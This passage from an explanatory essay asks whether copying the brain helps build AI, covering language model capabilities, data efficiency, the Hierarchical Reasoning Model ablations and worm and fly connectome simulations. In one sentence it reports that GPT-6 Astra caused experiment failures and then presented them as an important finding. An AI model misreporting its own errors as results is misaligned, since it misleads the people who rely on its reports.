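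In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2024, Bahdanau said the idea came from translation exercises at school, when his eyes had moved back and forth between the two texts. He was imitating something people do, but he did not need to know how the brain does it.

A transformer learns to predict the next token of a text.

1. It turns each token into a list of numbers.
2. Attention lets each token collect information from earlier ones. An earlier token whose key matches the token's query with a score of s contributes a share of eˢ / Σeˢ. In "The cat slept because it", suppose the query for "it" scores 3 against "cat", 1 against "slept" and 0 against "because". Ignoring the other words, the shares are 84%, 11% and 4%, so the numbers for "it" now mostly reflect the cat.
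3. A small network transforms each token's numbers separately.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 through dozens of layers. It then converts the last token's numbers into a probability for every token that could come next.
5. During training, backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really did come next.

Language models are best described as de novo AI that borrowed an idea or two from biology. Their web of adjustable connections descends from simple models of neurons that researchers devised in the 1940s and 1950s, but little else in their design has a biological origin. In 2021, James Whittington and colleagues showed that a slightly modified transformer closely resembles existing models of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. By then, engineers had already been using transformers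 for four years.

### What language models can do in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is about how prime numbers are distributed and had been open since 1859. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. Thezvi's newsletter *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

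Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported a score of 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath collection of research-level problems. When the research group Epoch AI launched this tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it, according to QbitAI (September 2026). Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI briefly changed the scores of two other models on its announcement page, which made Astra's lead look bigger, but Astra's score stayed the same.

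The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on more ordinary work. It gives them real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and measures how often human judges find the result at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, and that Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reports a score of 41.3% for that model.

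The same models still fall short in many jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six of them on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each piece of work against the requirements that a human employee would have to meet, and the best two models met 65% of them on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples to follow, Claude Fable 5.1 made one that was too crowded to read.

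Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that depend on judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes similar unevenness in the company's own research, where its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* uses the term "Jagged AGI" for a system that is close to expert level in many tasks but well behind people in others.

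Like flight, this record supports the replacement argument for well-defined problems. An emulation of a competent Epoch researcher would meet Epoch's standard, because the standard describes what such a person does, but it would be no more likely than the researcher to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for the proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. But the models' weaknesses have been shrinking quickly. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt.

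### Learning from human writing

AI developers train language models on records of people thinking, whereas nobody taught an aeroplane to fly using recordings of birds. Critics of the replacement argument can say that this training amounts to copying the human mind through its products.

In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, a language model that has only been pretrained is a rough simulation of millions of writers, but not an emulation of any of them. Pretraining rewards it for predicting their words, whether or not it uses the same process they used to write them.

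The models do pick up some human habits. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models, like people, are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review of reasoning models in science, also cites research that used the internal states of good language models to accurately predict activity in people's brain scans. But the resemblance does not keep growing as the models improve. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found in 2023 that larger models were better at predicting text but worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. Linsley and colleagues found a similar pattern in how well vision networks predict the activity of monkeys' neurons.

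Imitation is only the first stage of training. Developers then give the model problems and reward it for solving them. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that had been trained on a large amount of human text but was given no worked solutions in this second stage. Its reward depended mainly on whether its final answers were right. Through trial and error, the model raised its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%.

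The recent proofs suggest how far such a model can depart from its sources. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. His first impression of the full proof was that it was completely different. If that holds up, the objection applies less to the best models than it did to earlier ones, although mathematicians will need months to work out which of the proof's ideas are new.

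The objection would be easier to assess if somebody could test what a model can do without human writing. DeepMind did almost this for chess when it trained AlphaZero on games against itself instead of human games. Nobody has built a general-purpose model without human writing, and it is hard to see where such a model would learn law or medicine. Language models are therefore weak evidence that engineers could have designed a broadly capable mind without relying on existing ones.

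Large language models give much more support to the third premise of the replacement argument, which is only about knowing how the biological design works. The training text contains what people know and many examples of how they argue. It also contains neuroscience textbooks, but the developers did not use these as a blueprint, and a complete connectome would not have helped them train GPT-6 Astra. Similarly, a person who learns chess by studying a master's games learns nothing about the master's neurons. The objection that the models learned from people is fair as a description of where their knowledge comes from, and it means that some of the credit belongs to writers rather than engineers, but almost none of it belongs to brain research.

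It may also help explain what the models are bad at. People write out proofs in full, but not exactly how to pick up a wet plate. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a November 2026 test in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. The best could play a toy piano. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack. An emulated person with a good enough simulated body would already have such skills, including the ones that person could not describe.

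Lack of text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a separate experiment that Laurente-Ticong recounts, new control software raised Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from 5 out of 10 attempts to all 10, without a change of model. In an announcement quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most AI systems built for the purpose. The gap in physical skill may therefore close without brain scanning.

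### How little data a child needs

Supporters of brain-inspired AI most often point to how much people learn from how little. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, who set up the BabyLM Challenge in 2023 to study this, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or

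27 × 10¹² / 10⁸ = 270,000

times as many as the child hears.

The ratio exaggerates the difference in some ways. Qwen3 covers 119 languages and dialects and a great deal of science and computer code, far more than any 13-year-old knows. Children also learn from what they see and touch. Yann LeCun argues that a four-year-old, after about 16,000 waking hours, has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models were trained on. Yet children who are blind from birth learn to speak fluently, so sight cannot account for most of the gap.

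A child also starts with whatever evolution has built in. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of two bits each, so it can hold at most about 775 megabytes, far too little to specify 10¹⁵ synapses one by one. Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that the genome must instead contain compact rules for wiring a brain that learns quickly. If he is right, AI researchers may be able to find short, valuable rules there, and the improvement argument is strongest in a case like that.

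Engineers have been getting more out of small amounts of text by other means. BabyLM is a contest to train language models on at most 100 million words. A modified transformer won the first contest, and most attempts to imitate childhood by presenting easy material first made little difference. In the second, no entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models. Entries that used more computation tended to score higher, even though the amount of text was fixed.

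In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how well a language model could do with only 200 million tokens of training text but unlimited computation. Training a large model on the same text many times usually leads to overfitting, in which the model memorises the text without learning patterns that apply elsewhere. They prevented this by penalising large weights about 30 times as strongly as usual, then combined the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the best version of this method needs about a fifth as much data as the standard one to reach the same accuracy.

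A fivefold saving is tiny next to a factor of 270,000, but it came from ordinary statistics, and it suggests that part of the child's advantage is the size of the brain. With 10¹⁵ synapses and 10⁸ words, a child has about ten million adjustable connections for every word heard. AI models need so much data partly because developers have usually chosen smaller networks and more text, since text was cheap and large networks are expensive to run.

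Other experiments have trained networks on recordings of a child's experience. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained one on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that a single child had worn between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned only to match words with the images that appeared at the same time. When it had to pick which of four pictures matched a word, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The experiment covered 22 common words such as "ball" and "car" and did not test how children learn grammar, but a generic learning method could evidently learn the meanings of those words from part of one child's experience.

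Learning to do something new after the initial training is a separate skill, and large language models have almost caught up with humans at it. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, puts players into unfamiliar games without instructions and counts the actions they take to work out what to do. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, according to the foundation's Greg Kamradt, whom OpenAI quotes. Both draw on earlier learning, since adults bring decades of experience to a new game and Astra brings its training. The case for studying the brain therefore now rests mainly on the initial training, which is enormously expensive.

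### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence presented a small network that appeared to show the value of copying the brain. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes it as a "brain-inspired architecture" with 27 million parameters, which learned to solve hard puzzles from about 1,000 examples. Leading language models at the time did badly on the same puzzles, despite having many thousands of times as many parameters.

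Sapient's researchers tested it on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier, simpler test in the same series as ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that paid online workers scored 77% on average.

The model has two modules that run at different speeds. The fast one updates its state, z_L, at every step, using the puzzle x and the state of the slow one, z_H. After T fast steps, the slow module updates once:

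z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)  at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)  after every T steps

The slow module was supposed to plan while the fast one worked out the details. The paper compared this to the brain's slow theta and fast gamma rhythms, which Lisman and Idiart had used to explain working memory. It also reported about three times as many independent patterns of activity in the slow module as in the fast one, similar to a ratio neuroscientists had found between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex.

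The model also has an outer loop, which the paper discusses much less. After the two modules finish, the model produces an answer, and the whole process starts again from where it stopped, up to 16 times. In training, the program corrects the model after each pass.

The model solved 40% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 5% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then tested it on hidden puzzles, and it scored 32% and 2%. The 32% score was still remarkable for such a small network, and ARC Prize ran ablations to find out what was responsible. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025) reports the results.

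The researchers first replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of about the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer scored within about five percentage points of the original, even without being tuned for the task. They then varied the number of passes through the outer loop, which nobody had advertised as brain-like. Going from no refinement to one extra pass raised the score by 13 points, and further passes raised it more, so the loop accounted for most of the model's performance.

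The model's training data included the example pairs from the puzzles it would later be tested on, and each puzzle had its own identifying label. When ARC Prize trained the model only on those pairs, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full version in the same set of experiments. Most of its skill therefore came from training on the test puzzles' own examples, and it could not attempt a puzzle whose label it had never seen. Language models have to solve a new puzzle directly from the prompt, so the comparison with them had made this model look better than it was.

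Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, followed this up with the Tiny Recursive Model, described in *Less is More* (2025). It has a single network with two layers and 7 million parameters, and it keeps a draft answer and some working notes. The network updates the notes six times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats. She argued that the slow and fast modules of its predecessor were just a current answer and the reasoning behind it, and that the design needs no biological justification. Her model solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, against 55% for its predecessor. Using one network to update the notes and revise the answer worked better than using two.

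| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, public puzzles | 27 million | 40% | 5% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, hidden puzzles | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, public puzzles | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, hidden puzzles | 7 million | 40% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not published | 98.5% | 95.0% |

*Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), which builds on both designs, likewise cites analyses that credit the gains mostly to repetition rather than the hierarchy. Repetition is brain-like too, since signals in the cortex constantly travel back to areas they came from, but engineers hardly needed to study the cortex to think of it. For some two thousand years, people have found the square root of 2 by starting with a guess, x, and repeatedly replacing it with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, this gives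 1.5, then 1.417, then 1.4142. If Latent Space is right that GPT-6 Astra is "lightly looped", meaning that it runs some of its layers more than once, a form of repetition has reached the leading models too.

CompressARC, a still smaller program with only 76,000 parameters, was not based on the brain. It learns only from the puzzle it is solving, by looking for the shortest description of the grids. This method follows a principle from information theory, that the shortest explanation of the data tends to be the best. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that CompressARC solved 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1.

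People would probably still cite the Hierarchical Reasoning Model as proof that the brain's organisation helps AI if nobody had run the ablations. These experiments were easy to run because the model was small and its code was public. Many older claims about the brain's contribution to AI have never been tested in a comparable way.

### Laboratories that still look to the brain

In 2025, the company Pathway introduced Dragon Hatchling, a language model made of artificial neurons that strengthen their connections when they are active together. It performed about as well as GPT-2-style transformers with the same number of parameters and the same training data. However, Pathway tested it only up to a billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to how it would compare with the leading models.

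Flapping Airplanes has more money. Its founders, the brothers Ben and Asher Spector and Aidan Smith, launched it in January 2026 with $180 million to find ways of training AI on far less data. They regard the brain as proof that much more efficient learning is possible. Despite the company's name, they do not intend to copy the brain closely, and they expect the best methods for computer chips to look different. They launched with a research plan and no published model, so the investment shows how valuable investors think data efficiency would be, but it is not yet evidence that ideas from the brain will make it possible.

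The Thousand Brains Project follows biology more closely. It grew out of Numenta, the company of the engineer and neuroscience writer Jeff Hawkins, who believes that the cortex consists of many copies of one learning module, each building its own models of objects. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) tested a program called Monty that works this way. Monty moves a sensor over a simulated object and records the features it finds and their positions. When it has several modules, they vote on what the object is. Monty learned 77 household objects from few views, recognised them at new angles, and could keep adding objects without forgetting the earlier ones, whereas a vision transformer that learned the objects one at a time forgot much of what it had learned.

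Recognising 77 mugs, tools and pieces of plastic fruit is much narrower work than freelance animation, and Leadholm and colleagues chose a task that suits a system built around shapes and positions. But language models do have the weakness that Monty avoids. Training them on new material tends to damage old skills, so their weights normally stay fixed after the initial training. OpenAI's current answer is to let Astra, in the company's programming tool, keep notes when its context window fills up and search its earlier work for details the notes left out. A person who couldn't form new long-term memories would have to manage in a similar way. Lasting learning on the job is therefore one ability that AI developers might still want to study in the brain.

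## Mapped and simulated worm and fly brains

Neuroscientists who study worms and flies have complete connectomes, which map every neuron in a nervous system and the connections between them. Chess programmers and the developers of language models could draw only on what masters said about their thinking and what people had written, respectively. If access to a brain makes it easy to design a better one, the first signs should appear in research on worms and flies.

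### A worm with 302 neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a map of its 302 neurons and several thousand synapses, which they traced through electron microscope images of very thin slices of the worm. Forty years later, nobody has built a simulation that does everything the worm does.

The map leaves out much of what a simulation needs. It shows where one neuron connects to another, but not how strong the connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the second neuron. If 20 connections could each be excitatory or inhibitory, 2²⁰, or about a million, different circuits would have the same map. Worm neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with, so some signals follow routes that are not on the map.

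Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues measured some of the missing information in 2023. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The responses often differed from what they expected from the map, partly because of the drifting chemicals.

One of the most detailed simulations is BAAIWorm, which a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2024. It models 136 of the worm's neurons, including their branches, and a soft body with 96 muscles in simulated liquid. The team did not know how strong the connections between neurons were, so it adjusted the strengths until the simulated neurons' activity rose and fell together as it does in recordings of real worms. As the body moves, the concentration of food around it changes, which alters the neurons' activity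 and so the next movement. The virtual worm swims towards food in a zigzag.

*A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) calls BAAIWorm remarkable given the money spent on it, but says its behaviour is limited and often inaccurate. BAAIWorm also can't learn to associate smells with experiences, as real worms do.

### Two models of the fly brain

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the connectome of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Researchers had also estimated from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it probably excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. The original worm map had not provided this information.

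Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map into about the simplest simulation possible. Whenever neurons fire, neuron i receives an input of

w × Σ A(i, j) · s(j)

Here s(j) is 1 if neuron j has just fired and 0 otherwise. A(i, j) is the number of synapses from j to i, made negative if j is inhibitory. If one neuron with 30 synapses onto i excites it while another with 10 inhibits it, the net input is 20w. The input leaks away over time, but if enough builds up, neuron i fires. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) points out that every neuron in the model has the same properties, and that w is a single number for the whole brain, which the researchers set by trial and error.

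They then activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar and noted which others fired, including one that makes the fly extend its proboscis to feed. They tested predictions like these by switching the same neurons on or off in living flies. By their own count, 91% of the predictions they tested were right. That is impressive for such a crude model, but the tests mostly covered feeding and grooming, which involve fairly short routes from sense organ to muscle. Other behaviour will be harder to check because the best recordings cover only about 1% of a fly's neurons, according to Schons.

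In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues studied the part of the fly brain that detects motion. They knew how its 64 cell types connect but not how each type behaves. They assumed all cells of one type are alike, which left only 734 unknown numbers for a network of tens of thousands of neurons. To find these numbers, they used deep learning to train the network to estimate motion in videos.

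The training included no recordings from flies, yet the simulated cells behaved much like the real ones in 26 earlier studies. For example, the cells that respond to movement in one direction did so in the simulation too. But the researchers had to know what the circuit was for, because the wiring did not determine the cells' behaviour until they added the assumption that the circuit detects motion.

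Seung (2024) studied the fly's map directly, without a simulation, in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*. He predicted that six types of cell in the fly's visual system detect the angle of an edge, much like the cells Hubel and Wiesel found in cats. He also predicted that other cells combine these signals to detect more complex shapes. Researchers still have to test these predictions. Seung could make them partly because he knew what such a circuit looks like in other animals.

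None of these fly models can learn from experience, whereas real flies quickly learn to avoid a smell paired with an electric shock. An external algorithm adjusted Lappalainen and colleagues' network during training, and the network stayed fixed afterwards. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that a true emulation must include the changes in wiring that brain activity causes, along with hormones and some non-neuronal cells. No existing brain model has all of these.

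### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned its antennae and ate a banana, with a simulated brain shown beside it. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. The program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds.

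1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates which other neurons fire.
3. The program reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. It translates their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
4. Separate controllers, which engineers had already trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The movement changes what the fly senses next.

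The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. It admits that the activity in the visual system is somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. It also admits that the simulation largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

Critics objected that the brain model contributed very little to the simulated fly's behavior. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn commands into steps, and Eon simulated none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if the whole connectome were replaced by a short script that made the body groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk.

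In *The digital sphinx*, University of Washington biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team connected a simulated worm connectome to the body of a virtual fly and trained additional networks to link the two. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. Realistic movement is therefore poor evidence that a simulated brain works like the real one. Philip Shiu, who now leads engineering at Eon, partly agreed. He told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy".

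Brunton's team suggested that a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's. Reviewers replied that the team should have tested this. One pointed out that a worm's wriggling and walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's circuits may have helped.

### Maps that include the nerve cord

Researchers had already mapped the fly's brain and nerve cord separately. In June 2026 a team led by researchers at Harvard and Princeton published a connectome that joins the two. According to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and 'Spinal Cord'*, they found that local circuits near the legs, wings and other body parts control much of the fly's behaviour. In September another group published the first complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First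 complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the work at 44 person-years.

Hobbyists soon posted videos of the male fly's brain playing computer games and driving a robot. Mineault checked the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from the senses to the muscles. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on a single song, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw.

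The comparison between the sexes is more relevant to designing a better mind. Slightly under 5% of the neurons in the male's brain are missing from the female's or differ from hers, and 12% show differences in wiring. Most sensory and motor neurons are the same in both. The differences lie mainly in areas that select behaviour, and they help make a male court a female and sing to her. A fairly small change to a brain can therefore alter behaviour greatly without disrupting the rest, as the improvement argument requires. But evolution had millions of years to adjust both versions, and neither sex is an improved form of the other.

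In November 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated an entire mouse cortex, with almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, so they had to estimate most of the connections. The simulation also had no body, so they couldn't compare its behaviour with a mouse's.

### Could neuroscientists understand a microprocessor?

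These simulations may be hard to learn from only because the data are incomplete. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers fully understand and that ran many early home computers and games. Enthusiasts had photographed it, traced its 3,510 transistors and their connections, and built a simulation that could run the original software.

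Jonas and Kording could therefore record and change any part of the chip. First they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Some of the rest stopped only one game. Such a transistor probably does something basic, such as helping to add numbers, in a way that only one of the games needed, rather than being specialized for a game like Donkey Kong.

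They also looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the picture, as neuroscientists do with cells in the visual system. They found some, but these have no direct role in producing brightness. Other methods detected real features, including the chip's clock signal. The analysis did not reveal how the chip fetches instructions, stores numbers and calculates with them.

A brain may suit these methods better than a chip does, partly because brains usually survive the loss of a single neuron and large groups of neurons do similar jobs. Jonas and Kording also started without a theory, whereas someone who suspected that the chip stored its instructions in memory could have looked for evidence of that. Still, they had perfect data on a device with fewer parts than a fly has neurons, and they could not work out its algorithms. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects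 the algorithms of an emulated brain to become obvious once its operators can see everything.

### A circuit that nobody designed

The 6502's designers intended people to understand it, but evolution doesn't select for designs that people can understand. In 1996, the British researcher Adrian Thompson showed how strange evolved designs can be. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a signal of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. He started with random designs on a reconfigurable chip, kept those that did best, altered them slightly and repeated this for several thousand generations.

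The final circuit worked almost perfectly, with only 37 components and no clock. Some components had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. It also did worse when he loaded the design onto a different part of the chip. It apparently relied on physical side effects that a perfect wiring diagram would have left out, such as tiny electrical disturbances between neighbouring components. Thompson could not readily explain how it used them.

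Brains may contain many such tricks, but Byrnes uses Thompson's circuit to argue that designers can often ignore them. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he says that if a part of the brain does something useful, people should be able to find out what it does and write ordinary code that does the same. The slower of Thompson's signals repeats every millisecond and the faster one every tenth of a millisecond, so a program with a timer can easily tell them apart. Similarly, one line of Python can produce a rhythm, even though decades of research have not fully explained how about 30 neurons in a lobster produce the rhythm that moves its stomach.

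The argument is convincing when people can state the function in a sentence, but it is weaker for abilities that nobody can yet specify, such as good judgement. Byrnes himself makes an exception for instincts, which may have evolved to suit hundreds of unrelated situations and have no simple description.

### Does a simulation require understanding?

Hanson thinks measuring each type of cell would be enough to emulate a brain. Byrnes replies in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* that people building a simulation have to leave out some of the many ways neurons influence one another, and can't tell which omissions matter unless they understand what the parts are for.

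One of his examples is the way animals learn to avoid food that made them ill, even if the illness comes hours after the meal. A new taste sets off chemical changes in certain neurons that begin within about half an hour and can last for eight hours. A researcher who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would get confusing results and might never discover why.

The 6502 microprocessor is a partial counterexample, since enthusiasts built a working simulation of it largely by copying its connections. But they already knew exactly how a transistor behaves, and nobody knows exactly how most neurons behave.

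A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that individual neurons matter less in larger brains, so rough models of them might be good enough for a simulation. That depends on whether the models' errors are random or all in the same direction. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 equally strong inputs. If the simulation gets each one wrong by about 20% at random, most of the errors cancel, and the total is off by about 2%. But if it makes every input 20% too strong, the total is 20% too high. Another commenter gives LSD as an example of the second kind of error, because a tiny dose affects signals throughout the brain in the same way and completely changes a person's experience.

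The fly models fall between the two positions. Shiu and colleagues made good predictions without a theory of how the brain controls feeding, which counts against the strongest version of Byrnes's view. But they already knew which neurons detect sugar and which one extends the proboscis, and Lappalainen and colleagues needed to know what their circuit was for. Measurement may be enough for fast, direct pathways but not for processes that depend on slow chemical changes.

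An emulation made by measurement alone would be hard to improve. Byrnes compares it to a file of unreadable code that most changes would break. People who had reverse-engineered the brain could try much more ambitious changes, such as training a new mind with ten times as many neurons in its cortex. He considers this dangerous and would prefer the unreadable copy if he thought anyone could make one.

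### Predicting the brain without explaining it

In a third approach, some neuroscientists train large AI models to predict brain activity without copying the brain's cells or knowing its algorithms. In 2025 Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained one on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching action films. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* reports that the model can predict how the neurons would respond to new images. The Transmitter's *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026) describes a similar plan for people, using about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 volunteers.

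Neuroscientists disagree about what they would learn from such models. In November 2026, Brunton and Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether a model that predicts brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body (The Transmitter, *Future of AI brain models sparks debate*, 2026).

The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* argues that large groups of neurons produce similar patterns of activity in different individuals, so a model trained on many brains can learn what they have in common. Researchers can also run thousands of experiments on a model and repeat only the most promising ones on animals. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, accept that these models are useful but say researchers still have to connect a model's calculations to what neurons do.

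A study from York University in Canada shows why that step is difficult. WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026) reports that the York team used vision models to predict neurons, which is the usual test, and also used neurons to predict the models' internal features. The models predicted the neurons well, but the neurons predicted many of the models' features poorly. A model can therefore match the brain's activity while relying on features with no obvious counterpart in the brain. Improving such a model might produce better AI, but would not necessarily improve anything the brain does.

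Another objection is that a brain depends on its body. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that feedback from an animal's body and the mechanics of its limbs shape what its brain does. If so, a model trained only on brain recordings will miss part of the explanation, though this is probably a bigger problem for explaining walking than for explaining mathematics.

### Has anyone improved a simulated brain?

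Nobody appears to have edited a simulation of a whole nervous system so that it outperforms the animal. This is unsurprising, because existing simulations reproduce only a small part of what the animals can do. Researchers often edit these simulations, but usually by silencing neurons to find out what those neurons do.

The closest case involves a small circuit that makes a worm back away when somebody taps its dish. In 2020 Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner and colleagues took a model of this circuit, kept its wiring, and searched for new connection strengths until it could park a small robot car. It did about as well as standard neural networks on a range of control tasks, and sometimes better, with far fewer connections. The worm's wiring was thus useful for a task worms don't do. However, Hasani and colleagues had replaced most of the circuit's other properties, and parking a car is far simpler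 than general reasoning. Hasani later co-founded Liquid AI, whose 2025 language models rely mainly on convolution and attention rather than the worm's wiring.

Flies have provided a clearer example of a useful algorithm. In 2017 Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha studied how a fly's brain tells smells apart. Some 2,000 cells each receive a random handful of about 50 types of input. Inhibition then silences all but the most active 5%, and the remaining 100 or so act as a label for the smell. Similar smells produce overlapping labels, so a fly can apply what it has learned about one smell to another like it.

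Computer scientists use a similar method, called locality-sensitive hashing, to find similar items in large collections. Their version usually compressed the data, while the fly expands it and then keeps only the strongest responses. Dasgupta and colleagues copied these differences and found similar images and words more accurately than with the standard method. They could do this without a complete connectome or a simulated brain because they knew roughly how the circuit works and recognised that it solves a problem computer scientists had already defined. Carlos Ribeiro, who helped to map the male fly, told Live Science, in *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, that the design of the fly's nervous system "could suggest principles" for more efficient artificial systems, though this is still a hope.

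Living brains have been easier to improve than simulated ones. In 1999 Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for part of a receptor that helps synapses strengthen. The mice learned faster and remembered longer than ordinary mice in several tests, although nobody had a mouse connectome or a full theory of mouse memory. Two years later, other researchers found that the same change made the mice more sensitive to lasting pain from inflammation, which tests of memory alone would not have revealed.

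## A human brain emulation as a starting point

The worm and fly simulations are too incomplete to settle how easily people could improve a working copy of a brain. Some people think a human emulation that could talk, learn and hold down a job would be easy to improve because of the experiments it would make possible. Others doubt this because nobody would yet understand how the emulated brain works.

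### What its operators could do

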